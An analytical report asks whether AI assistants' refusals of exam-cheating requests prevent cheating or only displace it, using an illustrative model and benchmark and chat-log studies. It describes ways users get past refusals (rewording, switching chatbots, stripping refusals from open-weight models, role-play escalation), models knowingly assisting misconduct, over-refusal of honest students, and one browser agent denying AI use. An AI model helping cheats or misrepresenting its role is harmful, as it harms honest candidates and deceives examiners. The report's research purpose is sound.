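# Do AI Assistants' Refusals Reduce Cheating in Exams and Contests, or Move It Elsewhere?

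## What the question is and how assistants decline to help

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini can answer most of the questions that schools, universities and contest organisers set. They sometimes decline because the request looks like cheating. These refusals might reduce cheating or only move it elsewhere, and almost nobody has measured which.

In June 2026, a screenshot of one such refusal spread online in India. A student had apparently asked ChatGPT an exam question, and it replied that the user seemed to be taking an exam and that ethical rules did not allow it to answer. Andhrajyothy (2026), a Telugu news outlet, based its report on that screenshot alone, so the exchange could be a joke or a fake. The public's comments are more useful than the story. Some people asked how ChatGPT could have suspected an exam, and others answered that the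 student had probably revealed it by accident.

Suppose the screenshot is genuine and the exam is still running. The student can give up and write what they know. They can ask again, leaving out the words that gave the exam away or claiming that the question comes from last year's paper. They can open a rival app or use an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter without the developer's control. They can also message a friend or look at the notes in their bag.

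The company presumably hopes the student will give up. Nearly everything else on that list is displacement, meaning that the student still cheats after the refusal, by rewording the request or turning to another tool, person or method. Using notes is an exception if the exam is open-book, because the refusal has then led the student to follow the rules.

A determined cheater looks for another route after a refusal. A marginal cheater cheats only while it is easy or the rule is unclear. The same person can be marginal on a weekly problem sheet and determined in the exam that decides a university place, so the terms are better applied to a person in a given situation than to a type of person. How much cheating refusals prevent depends largely on the catch rate, which is the share of cheating requests that an assistant refuses, and the abandonment rate, which is the share of refused cheaters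 who drop the attempt altogether. An assistant could refuse nine in ten cheating requests and still prevent no cheating if everyone it refused went elsewhere.

### Cheating depends on local rules

Cheating means breaking the rules of a particular exam, assignment or contest, so no request is cheating in itself. California State University San Marcos's *Academic Integrity and AI* warns students that one class may allow what another treats as academic dishonesty, and that even brainstorming with AI can be a violation without permission. University of South Carolina's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a student who uses a chatbot to solve an equation or generate a line of code, which counts as unauthorised assistance unless the instructor has permitted it.

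The amount of help matters too. Basu (2026), in *When AI becomes part of academic work, what counts as cheating?*, contrasts correcting grammar with asking for a whole essay, and finding an error in code with submitting a program that the student cannot explain. These distinctions are sensible, but instructors and contest organisers can draw the line elsewhere. For example, the organisers of one programming contest may ban AI while those of another invite its use.

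The assistant sees almost none of this. The rules are in a syllabus, on the cover of the exam paper or in the invigilator's spoken instructions. The assistant learns them only if the user types them in, which a cheat has every reason not to do. Knowing the user's university would not help much either. The University of Southern California gives students access to ChatGPT Edu, a version for universities, but USC's *Generative AI and ChatGPT Edu* stresses that this access changes no policy and that instructors still set the rules for their own courses.

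It is even harder to tell a live exam paper from a past one. A question marked "6 marks" looks the same whether a student is sitting the exam, a student is revising from old papers, or a teacher wants a model answer. A live paper's questions should be missing from the model's training data because they are new, but so are questions from last month's mock exam or a worksheet that a teacher wrote yesterday. Sometimes the user mentions an exam or a photo shows a countdown timer, but mock exams also have timers, and a careful cheat can crop the timer out of the photo.

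An assistant can therefore make two kinds of error. It can help someone cheat, or it can make a false refusal, which means refusing a request that breaks no rule. A false refusal affects a compliant user, someone whose request is within the rules that apply to them. Asking the user does not solve the problem, because an honest student and a cheat would both type "This is a past paper". An assistant that accepts this explanation will help cheats, and one that rejects it will refuse honest students.

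### Three ways of declining

A refusal, in the broad sense, is any case of an assistant's declining to give the help that the user asked for. It takes three forms:

- In a flat refusal the assistant gives no answer and usually a reason, as in the Indian screenshot.
- In redirection the assistant offers guided help, such as hints and questions, in place of the answer. The homework reminders in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), which steer teenagers who seem to be taking a shortcut towards a step-by-step Study Mode, are of this kind.
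- In a switch-off the company disables a function for everyone for a set period, as Chinese companies have done during the gaokao, the national university entrance exam.

Flat refusals and redirection both depend on a judgement about one request, so a user can try to change the judgement by rewording the request. A switch-off involves no judgement about the user, so rewording doesn't get around it. However, it also affects people who have no exam that week.

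Redirection is probably the gentlest option for homework, since a student who wanted to learn loses little. It suits a closed exam badly, because a hint on how to start question 4 is forbidden just as the answer is. For a strong candidate who is briefly stuck, the hint may be worth nearly as much as the answer.

### What the companies have written down

OpenAI has the most explicit rule. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, forbid using its services for "academic dishonesty" but do not define the phrase. They list it with fraud, impersonation and election interference, under a heading about empowering people. OpenAI also forbids users to circumvent its safeguards, which on a plain reading covers rewording a request to get past a refusal. Users who break the rules may lose access, and can appeal.

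Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, by contrast, says users may not "plagiarize or submit AI-assisted work without proper permission or attribution", which it classes as a fraudulent or abusive practice. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a third-party summary. Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) had instead banned plagiarism and "other forms of academic dishonesty". The newer wording doesn't mention schools, so it seems to cover contests too, and it refers to permission, which suits rules that differ between exams and contests. But the word "or" leaves it unclear whether attribution without permission is enough, as when a candidate openly credits Claude in an exam that bans it. The policy also forbids the act of submitting the work, which happens outside the chat.

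In the same policy, Anthropic also requires a qualified person to review any AI recommendation on whether a student has committed academic misconduct before anyone acts on it. A refusal in a chat gets no such review, although its consequences are much less serious.

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), last modified on 17 December 2024, bans frauds and "other deceptive actions" in general but does not name academic dishonesty. Its nearest specific clause forbids claiming, in order to deceive, that a human alone created AI-generated content. A student who hands in a Gemini essay under their own name arguably does that. The clause fits less well when a student copies a multiple-choice answer from Gemini.

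### Rules for users and behaviour trained into models

All of these are rules for people. If someone breaks one and the company notices, it can act against the account. The rules don't make a model decline anything. To get a model to decline requests, a company has to train it to do so or add a filter, and it may describe the behaviour it wants in a separate document.

In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI distinguishes its rules for models from its rules for users. The Spec is a public description of how OpenAI's models should behave, and the company trains them towards it, while the usage policies set out what it expects of people. A user can break the ban on academic dishonesty and still get a full answer, or break no rule and get a refusal. Anthropic acknowledges the second possibility in its policy, telling users that running into one of its real-time blocks does not by itself indicate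 a violation.

The current Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the rules remain defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. OpenAI also concedes that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

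Values this general give an assistant reason to answer an exam question, out of faithfulness to what the user wants, and reason to decline, because cheating harms other candidates by making their honest marks worth less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a new passage on users who may come to regret a request, such as one for help with an angry email. Under this passage, the model may raise the point and help the user reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have made. For a student who might regret cheating, that seems to favour a reminder over a refusal. The passage does not address the harm to other candidates, which is the harder part of the case.

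Mowshowitz also found the Spec's chain of command essentially unchanged. OpenAI's rules outrank the instructions of a developer who builds an app on the model, and the developer's instructions outrank the user's. A school that runs its own tutoring app can therefore tell the model to give only hints, and a student's demand for the answer should not override that. In the ordinary ChatGPT app, no school's instructions outrank the student's.

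Anthropic's counterpart to the Spec is a document it calls a constitution, which Mowshowitz describes as relying more on character and virtue than on rules of action. A model trained this way could decline an exam question out of a general disposition towards honesty, even if no written rule mentions exams. The documents are therefore a poor guide to how often a given assistant declines, which can only be determined by testing.

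### What a refusal could do to someone who wants to cheat

Deterrence means giving up cheating because of an expected penalty or risk of being caught. A refusal by itself carries no penalty. The invigilator isn't told, and the student loses no marks. Students could lose their accounts under the companies' policies, but that threat deters only those who know of it and believe it, and a student who has just met a refusal can usually open a different app. Some students may be deterred because they wrongly believe that ChatGPT reports them to their school.

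A refusal adds friction, meaning extra time, effort and uncertainty for someone who keeps trying. How much that friction matters depends on the setting. Losing two minutes hurts a student taking a timed test with forty questions, but hardly affects one writing an essay due in a few days.

A refusal can also carry a norm signal, the message that the act is against the rules or disapproved of. Someone hiding a phone under the desk already knows this. The signal could matter more where the rules are vague, as they often are. OpenAI notes in *How can educators respond to students presenting AI-generated content as their own?* that many school districts and higher education institutions do not account for generative AI in their academic honesty policies. But where no rule exists, the signal may be false, and a student may conclude that their teacher forbids something the teacher would gladly allow.

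People who argue about refusals tend to rely on one or more of four claims:

- Refusals only move cheating. A reworded prompt or another app is seconds away, so nearly everyone who meant to cheat still does.
- Friction stops marginal cheaters. Some people cheat only because it takes a single paste, and a small obstacle is enough to make them drop it.
- Refusals teach or uphold a norm. A student who was unsure of the rules learns that AI help is probably out of bounds, and one who knew the rules gets a reminder at the moment of temptation.
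- The burden falls mainly on compliant users. Cheats have a motive to learn which wordings work, while the student revising from an old paper asks plainly and gets turned away.

The claims about displacement and friction contradict each other only in their extreme forms. If some refused cheaters give up and others don't, both claims are partly true, and the dispute is about how many give up. The norm claim is harder to assess, because a student might get the answer elsewhere today and still be less inclined to ask next term. The claim about compliant users is compatible with all the others, since refusals could prevent a good deal of cheating and still do enough harm to honest students to outweigh that benefit.

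## A model of who gives up and who goes elsewhere

A simple model can show how many refused cheaters would have to give up before refusals did more good than harm. The model below is original to this report, and its numbers are made up.

Suppose an assistant receives N requests for help with cheating, each from a different person. Call the catch rate d and the abandonment rate q, and assume that everyone who doesn't give up cheats by some other route. Then:

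- cheating prevented = N·d·q
- cheating displaced = N·d·(1 − q)

The assistant also receives H honest requests that look much the same, such as questions from past papers. It wrongly refuses a share f of these, which makes H·f false refusals.

If 1,000 would-be cheats ask the assistant for help (N = 1,000) and it refuses 60% of them (d = 0.6), it refuses 600 people. If 20% of those give up (q = 0.2), 120 don't cheat and 480 cheat anyway. The other 400 get their answers from the assistant, so 880 of the 1,000 still cheat. If the assistant also receives 9,000 honest requests (H = 9,000) and refuses 4% of them (f = 0.04), it refuses 360 honest requests, or three for every act of cheating it prevents.

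### How many have to give up

Whether 120 prevented acts justify 360 false refusals depends on how much each matters. Let v be the value of preventing one act of cheating and h the cost of one false refusal. The benefit of refusing is N·d·q·v and the cost is H·f·h. Setting the two equal and solving for q gives the break-even abandonment rate:

q* = (H·f·h) / (N·d·v)

If a false refusal is a tenth as bad as an act of cheating, h/v is 0.1 and q* is 36/600, or 0.06. Refusals then do more good than harm if more than 6% of the cheaters who are refused give up.

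That is a low bar, but it depends heavily on inputs that nobody knows. If honest requests outnumber cheating ones by ninety to one instead of nine to one, q* rises to 0.6. If a false refusal is a third as bad as an act of cheating, q* is 0.2, and the example above only breaks even. The ratio h/v is also partly a value judgement. Cheating in a licensing exam for nurses matters far more than cheating in a quiz worth 1% of a course, but an honest student who is refused loses about the same in both cases.

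A company can raise its catch rate by refusing anything that resembles an exam question, but it will also refuse more honest requests. Suppose a stricter assistant catches 80% of cheats and refuses 15% of honest requests. With q still at 0.2, it prevents 160 acts instead of 120 and refuses 1,350 honest requests instead of 360. If each prevented act counts as 1 and each false refusal as 0.1, the change adds 40 in benefit and 99 in harm. The stricter assistant's total benefit still exceeds its total harm, 160 to 135, so a company that looked only at those totals would miss that the change made things worse.

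The extra people the stricter setting catches are probably also harder to deter. The easiest requests to catch mention the exam outright, and many presumably come from people who haven't thought much about hiding it. Someone who has cropped the timer out of a photo has already made some effort and will probably make more. If so, q falls as d rises, and the stricter setting looks even worse.

### What makes a person give up

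In the rational-choice account of crime, people offend when they expect the benefits to outweigh the drawbacks, and after a setback they switch methods only if the same is true of the switch. POP Center's *Step 12*, a guide for police, applies this reasoning to displacement and adds that offenders tend to make whichever change is easiest. *Displacement*, a research review by Hesseling (1994), similarly notes that people are most likely to switch to alternatives that they know or that resemble the original. For a student whom ChatGPT has refused, the easiest change is to reword the prompt, and the next easiest is to try another chatbot, both of which are much easier than paying someone to sit the exam.

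A person gives up when the trouble of taking the next route, c, exceeds what cheating is still worth to them, w. The abandonment rate is the share of refused people for whom c is greater than w. The value of w is small for marginal cheaters and large for determined ones.

Among other things, w depends on the marks that cheating would add, the chance of getting caught and the size of the penalty. *The Market for Essays* (Burton and Rigby, 2013) reports choice experiments at three universities on essays that students buy and submit as their own. Half of the students showed some willingness to buy. Students valued an essay less when the penalty was higher, and those who rated their own ability more highly also valued it less. These were stated choices rather than real purchases, so the directions of these effects are more trustworthy than the amounts.

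*Psychological Determinants of Academic Integrity in the Use of Generative AI* (2026) argues that students also weigh how wrong cheating feels, how normal AI use seems and how much pressure they are under. If that is right, two students with the same marks at stake can respond differently to the same refusal.

A refusal raises c mainly by using up time, and a formula from a related problem shows how much the deadline matters. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models whether withholding a powerful AI model slows down people who would misuse it, and concludes that it delays only those who lack another route to something comparable. In Commey's model, a person's chance of having found a substitute by time t is 1 − e^(−λt), where 1/λ is the average time it takes to find one. The formula works as well for minutes as for the years Commey had in mind.

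Suppose a refused candidate needs five minutes on average to find another way to cheat. With three minutes of the exam left, the chance of finding one is about 45%. With half an hour left, it is over 99%, and a student with a week to write an essay is practically certain to find one. Searching early also helps more, because a chatbot that answers question 3 will probably answer the next 37 too.

So time pressure should raise q, at least among people who decide to cheat on the spot. But w tends to be largest in important exams, and anyone who plans to cheat can try a few chatbots on a past paper the night before and note which ones answer. Their c is then close to zero in the exam room. A timed exam could therefore have a high abandonment rate among impulsive cheats and a very low one among those who prepared.

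### The nearest thing to a measurement of q

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied what users of ordinary chatbots do after a refusal. Chatbot output is partly random, so the same model may refuse a prompt one time and answer it another. One request in the logs, for an odd episode of a children's cartoon, appears word for word in ten conversations, and the model refused nine times and complied once. Comparing users who were refused with users who got an answer to a near-identical prompt is therefore close to a natural experiment.

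Kireyev measured whether a refusal changed how likely users were to send another message, and could estimate the effect precisely for 13 combinations of model and user pool. In seven of them, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to write again, and in the other six it had no clear effect. In a separate classification of 3,046 follow-up messages, 58% of the non-empty messages retried or rephrased the refused request, and another 20% escalated, for example by asking the model to play a character without rules. In one pool of GPT-3.5-turbo conversations, 41% of the follow-ups were empty messages, which make the model try again. Spot checks showed that the model often produced the refused content the second time.

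These figures aren't estimates of q for cheating. The prompts were ones that a moderation tool had scored as at least slightly risky, and the two research platforms attract enthusiasts and testers. A user who leaves the chat may have given up or opened another app. In an exam, silence could also mean that a cheat got the answer, copied it and had no reason to write again. But many refused users in the logs try again immediately, and this sometimes works.

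### When the next tool refuses too

In the model so far, anyone who looks for another route finds one. Suppose instead that a person tries three tools, each of which refuses 80% of the time, independently of the others. All three refuse with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, so about 49% of people get help. To stop 80% of people, each tool would have to refuse about 93% of the time. Most people have another tool to try. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that 82% of 170 active users surveyed used at least two assistants.

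Different assistants' refusals are probably not independent, though. If a student pastes "my exam ends in ten minutes" into three chatbots, the same words are likely to trigger a refusal in all of them. *FalseReject* (2025) compared refusals of harmless prompts that look harmful. When GPT-4.5 refused a prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet also refused it about 67% of the time, and when Claude refused, GPT-4.5 also refused about 77% of the time. Independent refusals would overlap that much only if both models refused most of the test set. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. This is weaker evidence because a wrong answer isn't a refusal, but it suggests that competing models are more alike than their separate brands imply.

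If the three tools refused exactly the same requests, all three would refuse 80% of the time and switching would not help the student. Rewording the request makes switching more likely to work. A student who drops the mention of an exam after the first refusal might face refusal rates of 80%, then 40%, then 20%, and all three tools would refuse only about 6% of the time.

Differences in strictness matter even more. In *RefusalBench* (2026), refusal rates on prompts about biological research ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across 14 models from companies other than Anthropic. If one of a student's three tools refuses only 5% of the time, the chance that all three refuse cannot exceed 5%, no matter how strict the other two are or how closely the tools' refusals match.

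### If all the major companies refused together

One company acting alone can do little about the next tool. To see what changes when they all act, let g be the chance that a person gives up after any single refusal. If the next tool always helps, q is simply g. If every tool refuses a share d of requests, a refused person gives up at once with probability g. Otherwise the person tries again, and with probability d ends up back where they started:

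q = g + (1 − g)·d·q, and therefore q = g / (1 − d·(1 − g))

With g = 0.2 and d = 0.6, q rises from 0.2 to about 0.38, and the number of prevented acts rises from 120 to about 231. The increase comes entirely from people meeting more refusals, since they are no more likely to quit after each one. The abandonment rate thus depends on the other companies as well as on the cheats, and a rate that one company measured while its rivals were lenient would be too low if they were strict. The calculation again assumes that refusals are independent and that there is an endless supply of equally strict tools.

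Governments have tried something comparable with film piracy. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) compared how much heavy and light users of blocked sites changed their habits after three rounds of court-ordered blocking in the UK. In 2012 internet providers blocked The Pirate Bay, the most popular piracy site at the time. Its users went to other piracy sites and to VPNs, which make a visitor appear to be in another country, and the block caused no lasting rise in legal viewing. Providers blocked 19 sites at once in 2013 and 53 in 2014. These rounds reduced some piracy, and affected users increased visits to paid streaming sites by 8% in 2013 and by 7% to 12% in 2014. The 2014 gain was small in absolute terms, at roughly one extra visit per person every four to six months.

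Danaher and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of finding and learning to use another site, rather than to fear of enforcement. In 2013, visits fell at unblocked file-hosting sites, which many of the blocked sites had linked to, but not at unblocked torrent sites. A general fear of getting caught should have reduced both. This fits the rational-choice account, in which blocking works by raising c. The research covered only three months after each round, and the authors' research centre receives gifts from the Motion Picture Association. TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds* reports that a later study confirmed the result, but that some pirates may relapse over a longer period. Such a relapse would matter less for a three-hour exam than for a year of coursework.

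No court order requires AI companies to act together. A company that refuses while its rivals answer risks losing users, and Kireyev presents the drop in further messages after a refusal as bad for business, so each company has some reason to leave the refusing to others. Even if every company agreed to refuse, anyone able to alter an open-weight model could remove its refusals. Commey assumes that sophisticated users will do this, but that default safeguards will still deter some opportunistic ones. Coordination would probably affect cheating in the same way, stopping more of the marginal cheaters but few of the determined ones.

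False refusals would also do more harm if every assistant refused the same wording. Today a student whose past-paper question is refused can open another app and lose a minute. With no assistant willing to answer, that student would have no easy alternative either, and h would rise. If h/v tripled to 0.3, the break-even abandonment rate in the first example would go from 0.06 to 0.18.

A sudden, general refusal might even lead people to learn ways around it. *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* argues from China's block on Instagram that people who suddenly lose something they are used to will learn to evade censorship, and can then use the same tools to reach material the government blocked long before. Similarly, a student who installs an open-weight model for one exam week still has it the following term.

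### Cheating that becomes slower or worse

The model has also treated displaced cheating as equally harmful, but it will often do less harm than the cheating it replaces. A candidate who meant to cheat on fifteen questions may have time for only twelve after finding another chatbot, or the new chatbot may be weaker and get a third of the answers wrong.

Let s be the share of the original harm that remains after a person switches. The benefit of refusing, counted in whole acts of cheating, becomes:

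N·d·[q + (1 − q)·(1 − s)]

If switching removes a tenth of the harm, s is 0.9 and the benefit in the first example rises from 120 to 168. If nobody gave up, the benefit would be 60, still more than the loss of 36 from false refusals. Someone could therefore accept that refusals only move cheating and still defend them by arguing that it moves somewhere less useful to the cheater.

This argument holds only if s is below 1, which may not be the case. The second chatbot could be better than the first. A student who turns to a group chat may share the questions with thirty classmates, some of whom would never have asked an AI. If s is 1.1, the benefit in the example drops to 72. The harm also may not shrink smoothly. If twelve stolen answers are enough to pass, losing the other three doesn't change the result.

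### What happens to later requests

The count covers one round of requests. Some people who give up will cheat at the next opportunity, which the POP Center lists as displacement in time, so some of the 120 prevented acts would only be postponed.

Norm signals could have the opposite effect. If a term of refusals persuaded 5% of the 1,000 not to try again, and they did not cheat by other means, there would be 50 fewer acts in the following term. The effect might also spread. *Mathematical Modelling of Ethical AI Use in Higher Education* (2026) treats AI use as a coordination game, in which each student's best choice depends on what the others do, and includes a cost for differing from one's peers. In such a game, a small fall in cheating makes cheating less normal and can lead to a further fall. But in a class where nearly everyone already cheats, the same cost would counteract a refusal.

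Students are also good at finding excuses for breaking norms. In *It's OK Because*, Kim, Toyama and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 students about AI in their academic writing and counted more than 20 justifications. Some students said that copying AI text has no victim, and others said that a text is their own writing if it expresses their beliefs. A student who can justify AI use in these ways can probably also justify ignoring a refusal.

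Frequent refusals may weaken the signal further. Research summarised in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that brief refusals with no reason frustrate users more than informative or redirecting ones. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people each rated 18 responses from an AI system that refused never, occasionally or often. They liked refusals least, even less than wrong answers, which they recognised as less accurate than correct ones. Giving a reason made occasional refusals more satisfying, but not frequent ones.

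Those refusals were about not knowing the answer, and being satisfied with a refusal isn't the same as complying with it. Still, users learn from the reason given in a refusal that their request breaks a norm. If people stop caring about the reason once refusals become common, false refusals will make real cheats less likely to take the next refusal seriously, as well as inconveniencing honest users. They also teach honest users to hide their purpose, since a student who is refused for typing "exam" while revising will leave the word out next time. That removes one of the few clues that distinguish honest requests from cheating, so d is likely to fall or f to rise.

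### What a study would have to measure

Filling in the model would take at least the following:

- **The mix of requests (N and H).** The company sees the requests but not the rules, and the exam organiser knows the rules but doesn't see the requests. Somebody would have to combine the two.
- **The catch rate and false-refusal rate (d and f).** Researchers should measure both on the same version of an assistant, since a change in strictness moves them together. Real requests would be better than prompts that researchers invent.
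- **The abandonment rate (q).** This means following refused people across other apps, phones, notes and friends, and recording the time they had left and which other tools refused them.
- **The remaining harm (s).** The marks that people gain through the second route, compared with what the first would have given them, are a reasonable start.
- **The cost of a false refusal (h).** This includes the time an honest user loses and whether they find help elsewhere. The value of a prevented act (v) is for exam organisers to judge.
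- **Later behaviour.** The same people's requests and cheating over several terms would show whether norm signals last or wear off.

Instead of tracing everyone's route, researchers could randomly assign candidates an assistant that refuses or one that answers, leave both groups free to use anything else they can find, and compare how many in each group cheat by any means. The difference, as a share of would-be cheaters, is d·q.

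The difference would be small, which may help explain why nobody has measured it. If 10% of candidates would cheat with an assistant that helps, then under the assumptions of the first example, 8.8% would cheat with one that refuses. A study would need about 9,300 candidates in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level, and more if some of the cheating went undetected.

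## Tests of assistants: rewording, rival models and open-weight models

Researchers can measure a catch rate without recruiting any candidates, whereas an experiment on cheating would need thousands. They can write the requests themselves, send them to a model and count the refusals. They can also try the same request in several wordings or on several models, which shows how easily a person could get round a refusal. The most careful tests of this kind are about misconduct in research, not cheating in exams, and the difference matters a lot.

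*SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) contains 270 scenarios in which someone wants improper help with research, such as inventing missing results, disguising copied text or reviewing a paper without reading it. Each scenario has four improper versions, running from "most overt" to "most covert", and a benign version that asks for honest help with the same problem, for a total of 1,350 prompts. The four improper versions share the same situation and intent and differ only in how open the wrongdoing is.

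On average, the 16 models tested refused 79.4% of the most overt requests, 55.5% of the overt ones, 45.4% of the covert ones and 28.3% of the most covert. Newer models mostly refused more than older ones from the same company, but they also refused covert requests less often than overt ones. The share of would-be cheats an assistant refuses therefore depends on how many of them ask openly, which no test of models can measure.

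Among the most overt requests, the models refused 90.5% of those from people who didn't seem to realise they were doing wrong, 71.6% of those from people knowingly cutting a corner under pressure, and 76.2% of those from people set on deception. If the same holds for students, assistants are more likely to refuse a student who is confused about the rules than one who knowingly cheats as a deadline nears. That would help the norm claim, since a confused student can learn from a refusal, but it would make refusals less useful for stopping last-minute cheating.

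### Models often help with requests they recognise as misconduct

The models may rarely refuse because they miss the problem when a request is worded discreetly. Meguimtsop and Acuna (2026) tested this in *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests*, using eight models and the same 1,350 prompts. They asked the model in one conversation whether fulfilling the request would be misconduct, and made the request in a separate conversation.

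The models recognised 91% of the most covert requests as misconduct but refused only 33% of them. They recognised 98% of the most overt requests and refused 85%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went along with 5.9% of the improper requests it recognised, while GPT-4o went along with 72.5% of those it recognised.

A model that spots misconduct when asked to look for it may not check for it while writing a methods section, so the result doesn't show that the models recognise misconduct and help anyway. They also wrongly labelled about a quarter of the benign requests as misconduct, so the 91% figure overstates how well they tell the two apart. In the earlier example, with 1,000 cheats, 9,000 honest requests and an abandonment rate of 20%, a model that refused every request it flagged would prevent about 184 acts of cheating and turn away about 2,250 honest requests. That would do more harm than good even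 if a false refusal is only a tenth as bad as an act of cheating.

Refusals also depend on what the request asks for. Meguimtsop and Acuna changed one feature at a time in some of the prompts and kept the 116 rewrites that passed their checks. Turning an instruction into a question about whether the act is acceptable raised the refusal rate from 52% to 88%. Spelling out the facts that the output would hide raised it from 49% to 65%, and stating the person's motive raised it from 55% to 63%.

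Many of the most overt prompts ask whether something would be all right, and "refusing" such a prompt can amount to answering no. A student who wants the answer to a question doesn't ask for permission. The 55.5% figure for overt requests, which tell the model to do the work, is therefore probably a better guide than 79.4% or 85% to how models treat open requests for cheating.

### Instructions that raise the catch rate

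A company can make its assistant stricter without retraining the model by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places ahead of the user's messages. Meguimtsop and Acuna tried two additions to the system prompt. One told the model to assess, before responding, whether a request would assist misconduct. The other listed ten principles of responsible research and told the model not to help anyone violate them.

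| | Refusals of improper requests | Refusals of the most covert requests | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added instruction | 58% | 33% | 2% |
| Assess the request first | 87% | 76% | 6% |
| List of principles | 86% | 71% | 4% |

These are large gains for a paragraph of text. In the earlier example, the assessment instruction prevents 58 more acts of cheating and causes 360 more false refusals, while the list of principles prevents 56 more and causes 180 more. If a false refusal is a tenth as bad as an act of cheating, both do more good than harm, and the list has the larger net benefit.

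The gains varied by model. The assessment instruction raised DeepSeek-V3.2's refusals of the most covert requests from 8.5% to 86%, but Llama 4 Maverick's only from 5.6% to 31.1%. A university can add a list of principles to the system prompt of its own tutoring app, but a student who runs an open-weight model writes the system prompt and can leave it blank.

### Why exam questions are harder to catch

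Invented results are improper in any laboratory, so even a discreet request for them contains a sign of misconduct that a model could notice. An exam answer isn't improper in itself, and a student who pastes in only the question gives the model no sign of cheating, so a recognition rate of 91% can't carry over to that case.

If a cheat and an honest student send identical text, an assistant must refuse both equally often, apart from chance and any information it has about the account. The catch rate then equals the false-refusal rate, so the two cancel out of the break-even formula, leaving only the ratio of honest requests to cheating ones and the relative harm of a false refusal. With nine honest requests for every cheating one and a false refusal a tenth as bad as cheating, refusing bare questions would do net good only if more than 90% of refused cheaters gave up, which seems wildly optimistic.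 Refusals can work reasonably well only on people whose requests reveal that the question comes from an exam.

Redirecting people to an honest alternative also works less well in closed exams. Between 66% and 83% of the refusals that Meguimtsop and colleagues recorded, depending on the wording, explained the problem and offered such an alternative. A researcher with an unfinished experiment can report it as unfinished, but a candidate in a closed exam has no honest version of the request to make.

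*EduGuardBench* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing exam cheating. Of its 801 hostile prompts, 125 are about academic misconduct, and in 25 of those a student says that a timed, graded test is under way and asks for instant answers. To make the task hard, Jiang and colleagues began each prompt by casting the model as a teacher with a mistaken belief that justifies helping, which few students would bother to do.

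The 14 models gave the requested help on between 27.0% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 81.6% (DeepSeek-V3) of the 801 prompts. Most of the prompts concern other harms, such as drug use and self-harm, so these rates don't show how often the models refuse to help with cheating. Jiang and colleagues write in their main text that the models were most vulnerable on academic misconduct, but in an appendix they report no significant difference between the categories. They also give two incompatible rates for one model, Qwen2.5-72B. The large differences between models are probably real, but the smaller ones are too uncertain to rely on. All of the models date from mid-2025 or earlier. A student who asked without the elaborate role-play would presumably be refused more often.

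### What happens when the user asks again

Both benchmarks measure the response to a single request. Users can continue the conversation after a refusal, and many of those refused in Kireyev's chat logs did.

Alexander Alemi, an Anthropic researcher acting in a personal capacity, and the Cornell physicist Paul Ginsparg tested 13 models, according to Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper*, first published on 3 March 2026. Their requests ranged from an amateur's innocent question about where to post a theory of gravity to a plan to submit junk papers under a competitor's name. Some asked for a paper with made-up results. GPT-5 refused or redirected every request when asked only once. When the testers followed up with simple, neutral replies, every model helped with at least some of the requests, either by complying in full or by giving information the user could use.

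The follow-ups needed no technical skill or new argument, which suggests that anyone who can hold a conversation can reword a request. They don't change the catch rate in the earlier model, because it counts people's first requests, but they show how little effort the next attempt takes.

Versions of Claude resisted longest, while versions of xAI's Grok and early versions of GPT did worst. Alemi works for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, designed and ran most of the test, so there is some reason to doubt the ranking. But Meguimtsop and Acuna, at the University of Colorado, and Jiang and colleagues, who used DeepSeek-V3 as their judge, also found a Claude model the most resistant. In a similar test with a stricter criterion, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 produced usable fraudulent content about 1% of the time, compared with more than 30% for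 Grok-3.

Another limitation is that the test counted partial help as help, though it is more useful to a fraudster with weeks to write a paper than to a candidate with three minutes left.

### Browser agents that take the quiz

A browser agent is an AI system that operates a web browser by itself, clicking and typing. Instead of pasting questions into a chat, a student can now give an agent the login for the learning platform that hosts a course's assignments and quizzes, and tell it to do the week's work. Mills, in *The time to reckon with AI agents in digital learning spaces*, points out that such a student may never find out what the assignments were.

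In principle, it should be easier to make agents refuse than chatbots, because a chatbot sees only the question, while an agent also sees the page around it, including the word "quiz", the timer and any notice that bans AI. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) shows that an agent can act on a rule it finds there. The experiment tested three browser agents on online surveys in 270 runs. Google's Gemini agent refused in all 90 of its runs, after picking up from the consent form that the survey required authentic human responses. Perplexity's agent completed the basic survey in all ten runs that used a plain instruction. Anthropic's Claude agent also completed surveys, but it usually disclosed its role. It correctly identified itself as the AI involved 33 times, named ChatGPT once and denied any AI use once.

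A survey consent form that asks for human answers is much like a notice on the first page of a quiz. The three companies' agents behaved quite differently when given the same form, so the refusals evidently depend on what each company chose to build.

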